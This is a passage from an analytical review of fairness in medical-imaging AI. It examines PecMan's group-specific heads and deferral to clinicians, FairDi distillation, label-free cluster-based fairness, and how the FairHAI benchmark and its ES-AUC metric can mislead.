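The consolidator received a benign prediction from the female head and a malignant one from the clinician, and correctly output benign. This is learning to complement rather than deferral. In a hospital, it would mean clearing a lesion that a doctor had just called malignant, which would be hard to defend if the doctor was right.

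In another published example, the patient was a man and the gate selected both heads and the clinician. The male head and the clinician classified the lesion as malignant, while the female head, which had the highest gate value, classified it as benign. PecMan correctly classified it as malignant, so the head with the highest gate value doesn't always determine the output. PecMan was right in all four published examples, so they don't show how it fails.

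### Limiting the clinician's workload

Developers set a target, from 0 to 1, for how much the system relies on its models. The sum of the heads' gate values, averaged over all images, must be at least this target.

This constraint doesn't limit the clinician's value, and with two heads, the heads' total for one image can be as high as 2. A system could therefore send every image to both heads and the clinician and still meet any target. In the four examples, which come from a system set to 50% coverage, the heads' totals range from 1.06 to 1.55 and the clinician reads three of the images. Zhang and colleagues report that the clinician's share of HAM10000 did change with the target, so the constraint seems to have worked there, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

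An earlier system from the same research group, described in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has a stricter limit. Its gate values add up to one, and the target applies only to the option of using the model alone. If that option averages 0.3 and the target is 0.5, the training loss increases by the square of the shortfall, 0.04, times a factor that grows during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that without a constraint the gate would hardly ever use the model alone, because human experts are usually more accurate.

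### Which images reach which head

At 50% coverage on HAM10000, PecMan sent 34.7% of test images to the head for the patient's sex, 14.6% to the other head and the rest to the simulated clinician. This analysis counts one destination per image, although the gate can select several.

About 70% of the images sent to a head went to the one matching the patient's sex, compared with roughly half if the gate had chosen at random. Nobody trained the gate to recognise sex, so it must have learned features that are related to sex and help predict which head will do better. Mismatches were about equally common for men and women, with one sex's mismatches making up 6.9% of all images and the other's 7.7%.

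Zhang and colleagues call the mismatches "wrong" deferrals, but a mismatch matters only if the other head is worse for that patient. Masroor and colleagues tested each head on both sexes, without a clinician, using HAM10000 and PAPILA, a set of eye images for detecting glaucoma. The table shows the AUCs.

| | Female head | Male head |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, women | 0.959 | 0.948 |
| HAM10000, men | 0.930 | 0.951 |
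| PAPILA, women | 0.952 | 0.903 |
| PAPILA, men | 0.890 | 0.984 |

Using the wrong head for everyone would lower AUC by about 0.01 for women and 0.02 for men on HAM10000, and by about 0.05 for women and 0.09 for men on PAPILA. The routing analysis used HAM10000, where mismatches do little harm. If the gate made as many mismatches on a task like PAPILA, AUC would fall more for both sexes, and about twice as much for men as for women.

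### One fair model in place of several

*Fair Distillation* presents FairDi, a method that needs neither a group label nor a gate at test time. FairDi uses the group-specific heads only as teachers for a single new head, the student. For each training image, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities from the teacher for that patient's group. Imitating the teacher has a weight of 95% in the training loss, and Fair Identity Scaling has the other 5%.

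The student's AUC on HAM10000 was 0.955 for both sexes, slightly below the female teacher's result on women and slightly above the male teacher's on men. Across five medical-imaging datasets, FairDi reduced the average gap between groups from 0.059 with ordinary training to 0.017 and raised the average overall AUC from 0.849 to 0.914.

One model may do almost as well as two specialists, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether PecMan's separate heads are worth having. They compared PecMan on HAM10000 with L2D-FairDi, which chooses between the FairDi student and the simulated clinician. PecMan generally had higher AUC for men, for women and overall, and higher ES-AUC.

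However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of group-specific heads from the effect of combining predictions. L2D-FairDi picks one decision-maker for each image, while PecMan can combine two heads and the clinician. Combining predictions often helps even when the models don't specialise in any group, and Zhang and colleagues credit it for PecMan's strong results at 0% coverage. To separate the two effects, they could let L2D-FairDi combine its two predictions, or give PecMan two heads trained on random halves of the patients.

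### Does better allocation narrow the gap?

Zhang and colleagues also offer two mathematical arguments for the design. The first bounds regret, the extra expected loss from not relying on the best decision-maker for an image. If the expected losses are 0.1 for one head, 0.3 for the other and 0.2 for the clinician, and the gate weights them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the regret is at most 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.07, plus any error the consolidator adds.

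They present this as evidence that having several models to choose from reduces regret, but the formula doesn't compare the system with one that has fewer options. Adding a head can even increase regret if it improves the best available choice but the gate doesn't pick that choice.

The second argument concerns fairness. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in average loss between any two groups. Let $\Delta^*$ be what that difference would be under ideal allocation, in which every image goes to the decision-maker with the lowest expected loss. The allocation error $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the loss that imperfect allocation adds, averaged within each group and taken for the group where it is highest. The proposition is:

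$$\Delta \le \Delta^{*} + \bar{\varepsilon}$$

This is correct if the gate's weights add up to one, because each group's loss then lies between its ideal loss and that loss plus the allocation error. PecMan's gate values don't add up to one and its consolidator doesn't have to average the predictions, so the formula describes a simplified version of the system.

The proposition only sets an upper limit on the disparity, and the disparity can grow even when that limit falls. It therefore doesn't prove Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive allocation reduces disparity.

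| | Group A's error | Group B's error | Gap | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect gate | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 11 points |
| Ideal gate | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 6 points |

The imperfect gate adds 5 points of error in group A and 1 point in group B, so the limit is 6 + 5 = 11. A perfect gate would lower error in both groups and reduce the limit to 6, but it would triple the gap. The earlier hospital example, in which a fair model and a fair clinician formed an unfair system, is more extreme because ideal allocation created the whole gap.

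Better allocation would narrow the gap if, for example, it reduced errors more in the worse-off group without creating an equal or larger gap in the other direction. Whether it does depends on the patients, the heads and the clinician, so developers have to check with data.

Fairness methods for models working alone have widened gaps in this way. On PAPILA, FairDi raised women's AUC from 0.845 to 0.951 and men's from 0.827 to 0.986 compared with ordinary training. The gap grew from 0.018 in women's favor to 0.035 in men's. AuntMinnieEurope reports a similar result for a pneumonia model that was more accurate in men. Training meant to remove the bias improved detection more in men than in women, so the gap in detection rates grew.

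### Labels that the gate doesn't see

PecMan can assess a new patient without a demographic label, but training it requires a label for every patient in the training data, both to train the heads and to compute the group weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement limits PecMan where records are incomplete or unreliable.

Hiding the label from the gate also doesn't stop the system from treating groups differently. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies classifiers that use group labels in training but not afterwards. If other features are correlated with group membership, these classifiers use them to treat groups differently. If those features reveal group membership only partly, the classifiers also treat members of the same group differently. PecMan's gate could do both, because it sends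 most images to the head for the patient's sex but may send a woman's image to the male head if her lesion looks like those common in men.

Lipton and colleagues also found that leaving the label out generally gives a worse trade-off between accuracy and equal outcomes than using it openly. Hospitals usually know a patient's sex, so they could choose the head directly. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) argues for using such labels because medical staff routinely collect them, and applies group-specific models selectively so that no group's results get worse. But always choosing the head by group would prevent the system from using the other head when it is better for a particular patient. It would also make sex or race an explicit input, which can bring legal duties.

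Researchers disagree about whether routing should follow group membership. *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* (2025) treats the link as useful for diagnosing skin disease, because sensitive attributes can carry diagnostic information. Its model ties internal specialists to groups but lets each image draw on several specialists. This improved accuracy, while fairness stayed about the same as with other methods. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (2026) treats the link as a fault. In face analysis, it found that a gate trained on unbalanced groups sent each group mostly to a few specialists and left others underused.

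Sending a group's patients to their own head helps if that head was trained on enough of them. A small group may do better with a head trained on other patients, but the gate that chooses the head might not detect this if it was trained mostly on patients from the majority group.

Small groups are also the main obstacle to adding more heads. Training a head is quick, and took about five minutes in *Fair Distillation*. But developers have to validate and monitor each head, and retrain the gate and consolidator when the set of heads changes. PecMan's tests used only two groups at a time. Covering every combination of two sexes, four age bands and three ranges of skin tone would require 24 heads. HAM10000 has 1,438 malignant images, or about 60 per head on average, before any are set aside for testing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that groups discovered in the images could replace some of the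 demographic ones.

### Groups formed from the images themselves

In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) developed label-free hidden-cohort fairness (LHCF), a method that finds such groups without using demographic labels in training. It applies to models that work alone, without deferring to a clinician.

LHCF passes the training images through an already trained network and clusters the resulting features. It sets the number of clusters with a statistical criterion that balances fit to the data against the number of clusters, which gave seven for HAM10000. The developers then train the model with an existing fairness method, using the clusters in place of demographic groups, for example by minimising the loss in the worst-performing cluster.

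The table shows AUC for FairDi, the method that did best with LHCF, when trained with either demographic groups or image clusters. The results are averages over seven ways of dividing patients by sex, age or skin type, five of them on HAM10000.

| | Trained on demographic groups | Trained on image clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| AUC in the lowest demographic group | 0.851 | 0.869 |
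| Gap between the highest and lowest groups | 0.082 | 0.067 |

The gap between demographic groups shrank by about a fifth, although training did not use those groups. It also shrank for four of the five other methods tested, mostly by less, and grew from 0.095 to 0.106 for the other one. Including demographic labels in the clustering gave worse results on nearly every measure.

Masroor and colleagues explain this with a proof that no demographic group's average loss can exceed the loss in the worst cluster. The proof assumes that each demographic group consists of whole clusters, so that every cluster contains, for instance, only men or only women. This assumption fails in their own data, where the share of men in the seven HAM10000 clusters ranges from 39% to 70%, and the share of patients over 60 from 21% to 76%. When clusters are mixed, a group's average loss can exceed the worst cluster's.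 For example, if every cluster is half men and half women, and the loss is 0 for every man and 0.4 for every woman, the worst cluster's loss is 0.2, half the women's average.

A more likely explanation is that the clusters separate easy images from hard ones. The share of malignant lesions ranges from none in one cluster to 66% in another. In the six clusters that contain both benign and malignant lesions, an ordinary model's AUC ranges from 0.61 to 0.82, a spread much wider than the 0.013 gap between the sexes in *Fair Distillation*. The clusters with the most malignant lesions also have the most older patients, so training that concentrates on hard images would tend to help older patients without identifying them.

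PecMan could in principle have one head per cluster, so that training the heads would not require demographic labels. But clusters based on which cases are hard for a model may not reflect which cases are hard for clinicians. The physicians in Groh and colleagues' experiment were less accurate on dark skin, and LHCF's clusters corresponded only weakly to skin type. A deferral system that equalised errors across such clusters could still send patients with dark skin to clinicians who are more likely to misdiagnose them.

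## What medical-imaging benchmarks report about fairness and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested PecMan on FairHAI, a benchmark they created for systems that share decisions between models and clinicians. FairHAI measures accuracy, differences between groups and the clinician's share of the work in one test, whereas earlier benchmarks measured either the fairness of a model working alone or the accuracy of a model and a human together. It uses four public image datasets and divides the patients in each into two groups.

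| Dataset | Images | Task | Groups | Simulated clinician's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 9,948 skin lesions | Benign or malignant | Men, women | 98% |
| CMMD | 5,152 mammograms | Cancer or no cancer | Aged 55 or under, over 55 | 92% for the younger group, 98% for the older |
| CheXpert | 222,793 chest X-rays | Any finding or none | Men, women | 95% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 370,955 chest X-rays | Any finding or none | White, non-White | 95% |

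The images come from real patients, but Zhang and colleagues simulate the clinicians by randomly flipping some of the true labels, such as 2% of them on HAM10000. They chose the flip rates by assuming that clinicians' error rate is about 3% lower than the starting model's. They base the 3% figure on a review of AI for detecting bone fractures.

The tasks are simpler than clinical diagnosis, and disease is much more common than in screening. Cancer appears in half of the CMMD images, whereas fewer than 2% of the women in the British screening data that Dvijotham and colleagues used had it. About 90% of the CheXpert images have some finding. The X-ray labels are also imperfect because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. Luo and colleagues warn that errors in such labels can lead to wrong conclusions about fairness.

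### One score for accuracy and equality

FairHAI measures accuracy with AUC and fairness with equity-scaled AUC, or ES-AUC. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, introduced ES-AUC because a model that is equally bad for everyone can do very well on common fairness measures, such as the gap in equalized odds. Their formula divides the overall AUC by a number that grows with the differences between groups:

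$$\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}}{1 + \sum_{g} |\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_g|}$$

The denominator of ES-AUC is at least 1, so ES-AUC can't be higher than AUC. The two are equal only if every group's AUC matches the overall AUC.

One of Luo and colleagues' models in *FairVision* was used to detect age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, in 3D scans. Its AUC was 0.8763 overall, 0.8814 for women and 0.8670 for men. The differences from the overall AUC are 0.0051 and 0.0093, which add up to 0.0144, so ES-AUC is 0.8763 / (1 + 0.0144), or 0.864. With two groups, the sum equals the gap between their AUCs if the overall AUC lies between them.

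A system can raise its ES-AUC by becoming more accurate, even if the gap between groups widens. At an AUC of about 0.9, a one-point gain in AUC cancels out a widening of about 1.1 points in the gap. This ratio follows from the formula, and nobody chose it for clinical reasons.

Luo and colleagues' glaucoma results, also from 3D scans, include a real case. The table compares ordinary training with Fair Identity Scaling, their method, which gives some patients more weight.

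| | Ordinary training | Fair Identity Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all patients | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| AUC, women | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| AUC, men | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| Gap between men and women | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| ES-AUC | 83.5 | 84.6 |

Both sexes did better with the new method, which is a good reason to prefer it. But men gained more than women, so the higher ES-AUC does not mean that the groups became more equal.

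ES-AUC can also exaggerate a gap. Luo and colleagues' model for detecting macular degeneration in 2D images had an AUC of 82.3 overall, but 81.4 for White patients, 79.0 for Asian patients and 76.1 for Black patients. The overall AUC can exceed all three because it also includes comparisons between diseased patients in one group and healthy patients in another. The differences from the overall AUC add up to 10.4 points, although the highest and lowest groups are only 5.3 points apart. Each additional group adds a term to the sum, so scores based on two groups aren't comparable with scores based on three or more.

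### Scores across all levels of coverage

When a model and a clinician share decisions, the system's AUC varies with coverage, the percentage of cases the model decides. Zhang and colleagues therefore plot AUC against coverage from 0% to 100% and report the area under this plot, which is the average AUC over all levels of coverage. They do the same for ES-AUC. Both averages include levels of coverage that a hospital might never use.

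The benchmark compares three kinds of methods. ERM is standard training with no fairness method. GroupDRO and FairDi are fairness methods for models working alone. GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss, and FairDi trains one student model from group-specific teachers. The other four methods involve the clinician. DCE is a standard deferral method, Fair L2D adds a fairness penalty, and LECODU and PecMan can also combine the clinician's reading with a model's.

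Each cell below gives the AUC area and then the ES-AUC area, in percent. The last column has only the ES-AUC area.

| Method | HAM10000 | CMMD | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert (ES-AUC area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.33 / 90.48 | 88.28 / 84.24 | 90.51 / 90.27 | 91.56 |
| GroupDRO | 92.25 / 91.70 | 84.42 / 80.49 | 90.20 / 89.97 | 90.64 |
| FairDi | 95.92 / 95.61 | 91.03 / 87.57 | 91.43 / 91.03 | 91.44 |
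| DCE | 91.55 / 90.59 | 86.17 / 82.49 | 90.73 / 90.55 | 90.29 |
| Fair L2D | 93.97 / 93.61 | 91.95 / 88.57 | 90.97 / 90.84 | 91.47 |
| LECODU | 94.60 / 94.44 | 92.12 / 88.63 | 91.20 / 90.96 | 92.12 |
| PecMan | 97.63 / 97.21 | 92.91 / 89.70 | 93.01 / 92.22 | 93.54 |

PecMan had the highest AUC and ES-AUC areas on all four datasets, and Zhang and colleagues report that its lead was statistically significant on each. The most accurate system also had the best fairness score, so there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on these scores.

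On CMMD, the fairness method GroupDRO had an AUC area 3.9 points below ERM's and an ES-AUC area 3.8 points below. It also lowered both scores slightly on MIMIC-CXR but raised both on HAM10000, so its effect depends on the data.

Deferral didn't always improve results either. DCE scored lower than ERM on CMMD, and its AUC area on CheXpert was also lower, at 90.67 against 91.21. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DCE's design, in which one network both classifies and defers, generalises poorly from small datasets. That might explain the result on CMMD, but it is a less likely explanation for CheXpert, which is a large dataset.

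One of ERM's CheXpert scores must be wrong, because its ES-AUC area (91.56) is higher than its AUC area (91.21). ES-AUC can't exceed AUC at any level of coverage, so its area can't be larger either. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) prints the ES-AUC formula with a minus sign in the denominator, which would make ES-AUC higher than AUC. But the same error in FairHAI would have affected every method, and ERM on CheXpert is the only visible case where the ES-AUC area is higher. Until someone corrects the score, readers can't tell from the table whether FairDi or Fair L2D improved on ERM's ES-AUC on CheXpert.

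### Taking accuracy out of the fairness score

The disparity penalty is the AUC area minus the ES-AUC area, the part of the score that comes from differences between groups. It is larger when the groups' AUCs differ more.

| Method | HAM10000 | CMMD | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.85 | 4.04 | 0.24 |
| GroupDRO | 0.55 | 3.93 | 0.23 |
| FairDi | 0.31 | 3.46 | 0.40 |
| DCE | 0.96 | 3.68 | 0.18 |
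| Fair L2D | 0.36 | 3.38 | 0.13 |
| LECODU | 0.16 | 3.49 | 0.24 |
| PecMan | 0.42 | 3.21 | 0.79 |

PecMan has the smallest penalty on CMMD. On HAM10000, its penalty is half of ERM's but larger than LECODU's. On MIMIC-CXR, it has the largest penalty, more than three times ERM's, so its higher ES-AUC there comes entirely from accuracy, and the difference between White and non-White patients grew. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the published margins on PecMan's and LECODU's HAM10000 scores are between 0.07 and 0.15 points. Margins of about 0.1 would not easily explain the MIMIC-CXR difference.

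On MIMIC-CXR, both groups do better with PecMan than with ERM, but one benefits more, so the gap between them is wider. A group's AUC can't differ from the overall AUC by more than the sum in the ES-AUC formula, and the two areas imply that this sum averages about 0.9 points for PecMan and 0.3 for ERM. The worse-off group's average AUC is therefore at least about 92.1 with PecMan, while the better-off group's is at most about 90.8 with ERM. A strong egalitarian in Parfit's sense might still object to the wider gap, but most people probably wouldn't.

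By contrast, GroupDRO on CMMD reduced the disparity penalty by only 0.11 points and lowered AUC area by almost four points. Both groups probably ended up worse off.

Fair L2D does better on this measure than on the main scores. It has the smallest penalty on MIMIC-CXR and the second smallest on CMMD, and its accuracy is higher than ERM's on both. A hospital that cared mainly about equal performance could reasonably prefer it to PecMan based on the MIMIC-CXR results, but would lose two points of AUC.

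### How much of each score belongs to the clinician

ERM, GroupDRO and FairDi have no deferral rule, so they produce results only at 100% coverage. To calculate an area under the curve for them, Zhang and colleagues pair this result with the simulated clinician's result at 0% coverage. The area is the average of the two, so the clinician's result counts for half of the average even though these methods never defer to the clinician.

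This makes differences between the models look smaller than they are. If GroupDRO's area on CMMD is 3.9 points below ERM's and both models are paired with the same clinician, GroupDRO's own AUC must be about 7.7 points lower.

Joining the two points with a straight line also puts these methods at a disadvantage against real deferral systems, because it gives roughly the result of sending patients to the clinician at random. Even a simple confidence threshold might do better, because it would send the clinician the cases in which the model is least sure. PecMan's lead over FairDi therefore includes the benefit of choosing which cases to defer as well as any benefit of its group-specific design. Its lead over Fair L2D is a better guide to the benefit of that design, since both methods can choose which cases to defer. That lead in AUC area is 3.7 points on HAM10000, 2.0 on MIMIC-CXR and 1.0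 on CMMD.

PecMan has another advantage at 0% coverage, which FairHAI defines as the point where clinicians make every prediction alone. PecMan still combines their readings with its own models' outputs there, so the comparison is between assisted and unassisted clinicians.

On CMMD, the simulated clinician also has an accuracy gap between age groups, answering correctly 98% of the time for patients over 55 and 92% for younger ones. When a clinician gives only yes-or-no answers, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the two groups' AUCs are 98 and 92. With the age mix of the full dataset, the clinician's overall AUC is about 93.6 and the ES-AUC about 88.3, a penalty of 5.3 points.

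Half of that, about 2.65 points, goes into the CMMD penalty of each method with only two points. This is about two-thirds of ERM's penalty of 4.04 and three-quarters of FairDi's 3.46. The benchmark's designers therefore introduced most of the disparity that FairHAI reports for these methods on CMMD.

On the other three datasets, the clinician is equally accurate for both groups, so the clinician's half of the score adds no penalty. The table therefore understates the true penalty for a model alone, which is about twice the figure shown. For ERM on MIMIC-CXR, the penalty would be 0.48, still well below PecMan's average of 0.79.

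### Errors that ignore difficulty

The clinician in FairHAI is as likely to misread an obvious image as a subtle one. On HAM10000, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the ideal rule is therefore to defer whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, so results on these three datasets can't show whether a system has learned which images a clinician reads well or badly.

A deferral system can learn something about the clinician from CMMD, because the clinician's accuracy depends on the patient's age. But the ideal deferral rule wouldn't necessarily make the system fairer. If the system could infer age from the mammogram, the rule would defer younger patients when the model's chance of being right was 92% or less, and older patients when it was 98% or less. If the model were about equally confident in both groups, a larger share of older patients would be deferred to the clinician, even though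 the clinician is already more accurate for them.

Random errors also favour systems that combine predictions. If a model is right 95% of the time and a clinician 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one image in a thousand. The other's answer could then correct almost every mistake that either makes. In practice, models and clinicians tend to make errors on the same difficult images. Farzaneh and colleagues' physicians, for example, did worse on the X-rays that were hard for the model, whereas FairHAI's clinician is equally accurate on hard and easy images.

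The simulated clinician is also always slightly better than the starting model, and this will tend to make deferral look useful. Real radiologists aren't always better, as Dvijotham and colleagues' tuberculosis test showed.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the simulation provides a "controlled and reproducible benchmark setting" and they don't intend it as a complete model of clinical behaviour. They call the random flips a simplification, not a claim that clinicians' errors are unrelated to difficulty, patient group or workflow.

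This is a reasonable defence of a test that compares methods, since all of them face the same clinician. Real readings of hundreds of thousands of X-rays would also be very expensive to collect. But the defence works only if the methods would rank in the same order with a more realistic clinician, and they might not. PecMan and LECODU, the two systems that can combine predictions, took the top two places on CMMD and had the two highest ES-AUC areas on CheXpert. Their lead might shrink if clinicians made mistakes on the same images the models found hard. Zhang and colleagues could test this without new readings by flipping labels more often on difficult images and rerunning the benchmark.

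### What two groups can hide

Each FairHAI dataset has two groups, which makes training easier and keeps the groups large. But the non-White group in MIMIC-CXR combines people for whom a model may work very differently.

Luo and colleagues' glaucoma results show how combining racial groups can hide a gap in performance. One of their models for 2D images had an AUC of 83.8 for Asian patients, 79.7 for White patients and 76.5 for Black patients. Asian and Black patients combined could easily score about the same as White patients, so an audit comparing White and non-White patients might find no gap, even though the model did worst for Black patients. According to figures that Luo and colleagues cite, Black patients are more than four times as likely as White patients to have undiagnosed and untreated glaucoma.

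FairHAI also uses only one attribute per dataset. Its results for HAM10000 compare men with women, so they don't cover skin tone, which affected physicians' accuracy in Groh and colleagues' experiment. CheXpert includes age and race as well as sex, but the benchmark uses only sex.

### From ranking patients to diagnosing them

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital needs a yes-or-no decision for each one. Lotfinia and colleagues found with chest X-rays that a model can rank patients about equally well in two groups and still have very different error rates in those groups once it applies a cut-off. FairHAI reports no error rates at a clinical cut-off, so it doesn't show whether any of its systems comes close to equalized odds.

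Other medical-imaging studies report both kinds of measure. *FairEnc* (2026), on glaucoma detection, reports ES-AUC and an equalized-odds gap. That gap is either the difference in detection rate between the highest and lowest groups or the same difference in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

A model can become fairer as measured by the equalized-odds gap but less fair as measured by ES-AUC. When Luo and colleagues applied GroupDRO to macular degeneration, the equalized-odds gap between race groups fell from 42 points to 31, but ES-AUC also fell, from 74.5 to 73.1, and AUC for Black patients dropped from 76.1 to 73.7.

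The method in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, which adjusts the model's features separately for each group, had the reverse effect. It raised ES-AUC by race from 77.4 to 81.0 and AUC for Black patients from 79.5 to 82.2. But the equalized-odds gap went from 13.9 points to 15.2, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

AuntMinnieEurope describes a pneumonia model whose overall AUC stayed at 0.864 while its gap in detection rates widened, so the overall AUC alone did not show the change.

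AUC is especially awkward for a deferral system because the model gives scores between 0 and 1, while the simulated clinician answers only yes or no. If a "yes" counts as a score of 1, a healthy patient whom the clinician wrongly diagnoses as sick ranks above almost every sick patient whom the model diagnosed correctly. The system's AUC then depends partly on how the developers convert the clinician's answers into scores, which makes no difference to patients. Error rates in final decisions, which Madras and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

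### Benchmarks of models working alone

FairHAI follows an older benchmark, *MEDFAIR* (2022), in dividing patients into two groups. *MEDFAIR* tested fairness methods on many medical-imaging datasets, using models working alone. No method was significantly better than standard training, either on data like the training data or on data from elsewhere. That includes SWAD, a general method for making models more robust, which ranked highest on overall AUC and on AUC in the worst-off group.

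*MEDFAIR* used more datasets than most earlier fairness studies, so a large and consistent benefit from fairness methods should have been visible. Some methods may still be useful, because a test based on average ranks can miss a method that helps a lot on a few datasets and does nothing on the rest.

FairHAI's results for SWAD are similarly mixed. SWAD's AUC area was higher than ERM's on HAM10000, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but about three points lower on CMMD. FairDi looks more successful, since its AUC area was higher than ERM's on all four datasets. FairDi is newer than *MEDFAIR*, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other.

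A poorly tuned standard model would exaggerate the benefit of every fairness method. If the clinician's AUC on HAM10000 is 98, ERM's area of 91.33 implies that the standard model's own AUC was about 84.7. Masroor and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FairHAI, had earlier reported 88.9 for standard training on the same dataset, though they may have used a different split of the images. The baseline will be easier to check once Zhang and colleagues release their code, which they plan to do when a journal accepts the paper.

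Later benchmarks have mostly supported *MEDFAIR*'s finding. *FairMedFM* (2024) tested 20 foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to specific tasks) on 17 medical-imaging datasets. Differences between groups were common. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy depended on which model the researchers chose and how they used it.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) covers image models and models that combine images with text. It found that well-tuned standard training could match or beat specialised fairness methods, and that no fairness method was best on every dataset. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy was sharpest for methods that add a fairness term to the training loss, as Fair L2D does. RandAug, a general technique that randomly distorts training images, improved both fairness and accuracy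 on several datasets, although it was not designed to reduce bias.

This last finding fits the disparity penalties in FairHAI. Some of the apparent benefit of fairness methods may come from better training in general, which raises every group's accuracy and therefore ES-AUC. A developer could try better tuning and augmentation first, then check whether a fairness method adds anything.

Combining several fairness methods doesn't reliably solve the problem. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a tool that applies twelve methods, separately or together, at different stages of training. The tool can also compare groups defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women, whom separate comparisons by race and by sex can overlook.

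In tests on artificial patient records, each set designed to contain one kind of bias, methods aimed at that bias generally reduced it. Combining methods reduced disparities further on average, with a modest loss of performance. Results varied widely in a second test, which predicted two-year stroke risk for real patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, using clinical records instead of images. Some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made results worse.

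The artificial records contained the faults the methods were designed to correct, so success on them was likely. FairHAI's random flips are similar in that they produce clinicians whose mistakes a second opinion can easily correct. Results can be much less predictable when nobody has designed the errors, as the stroke data show.
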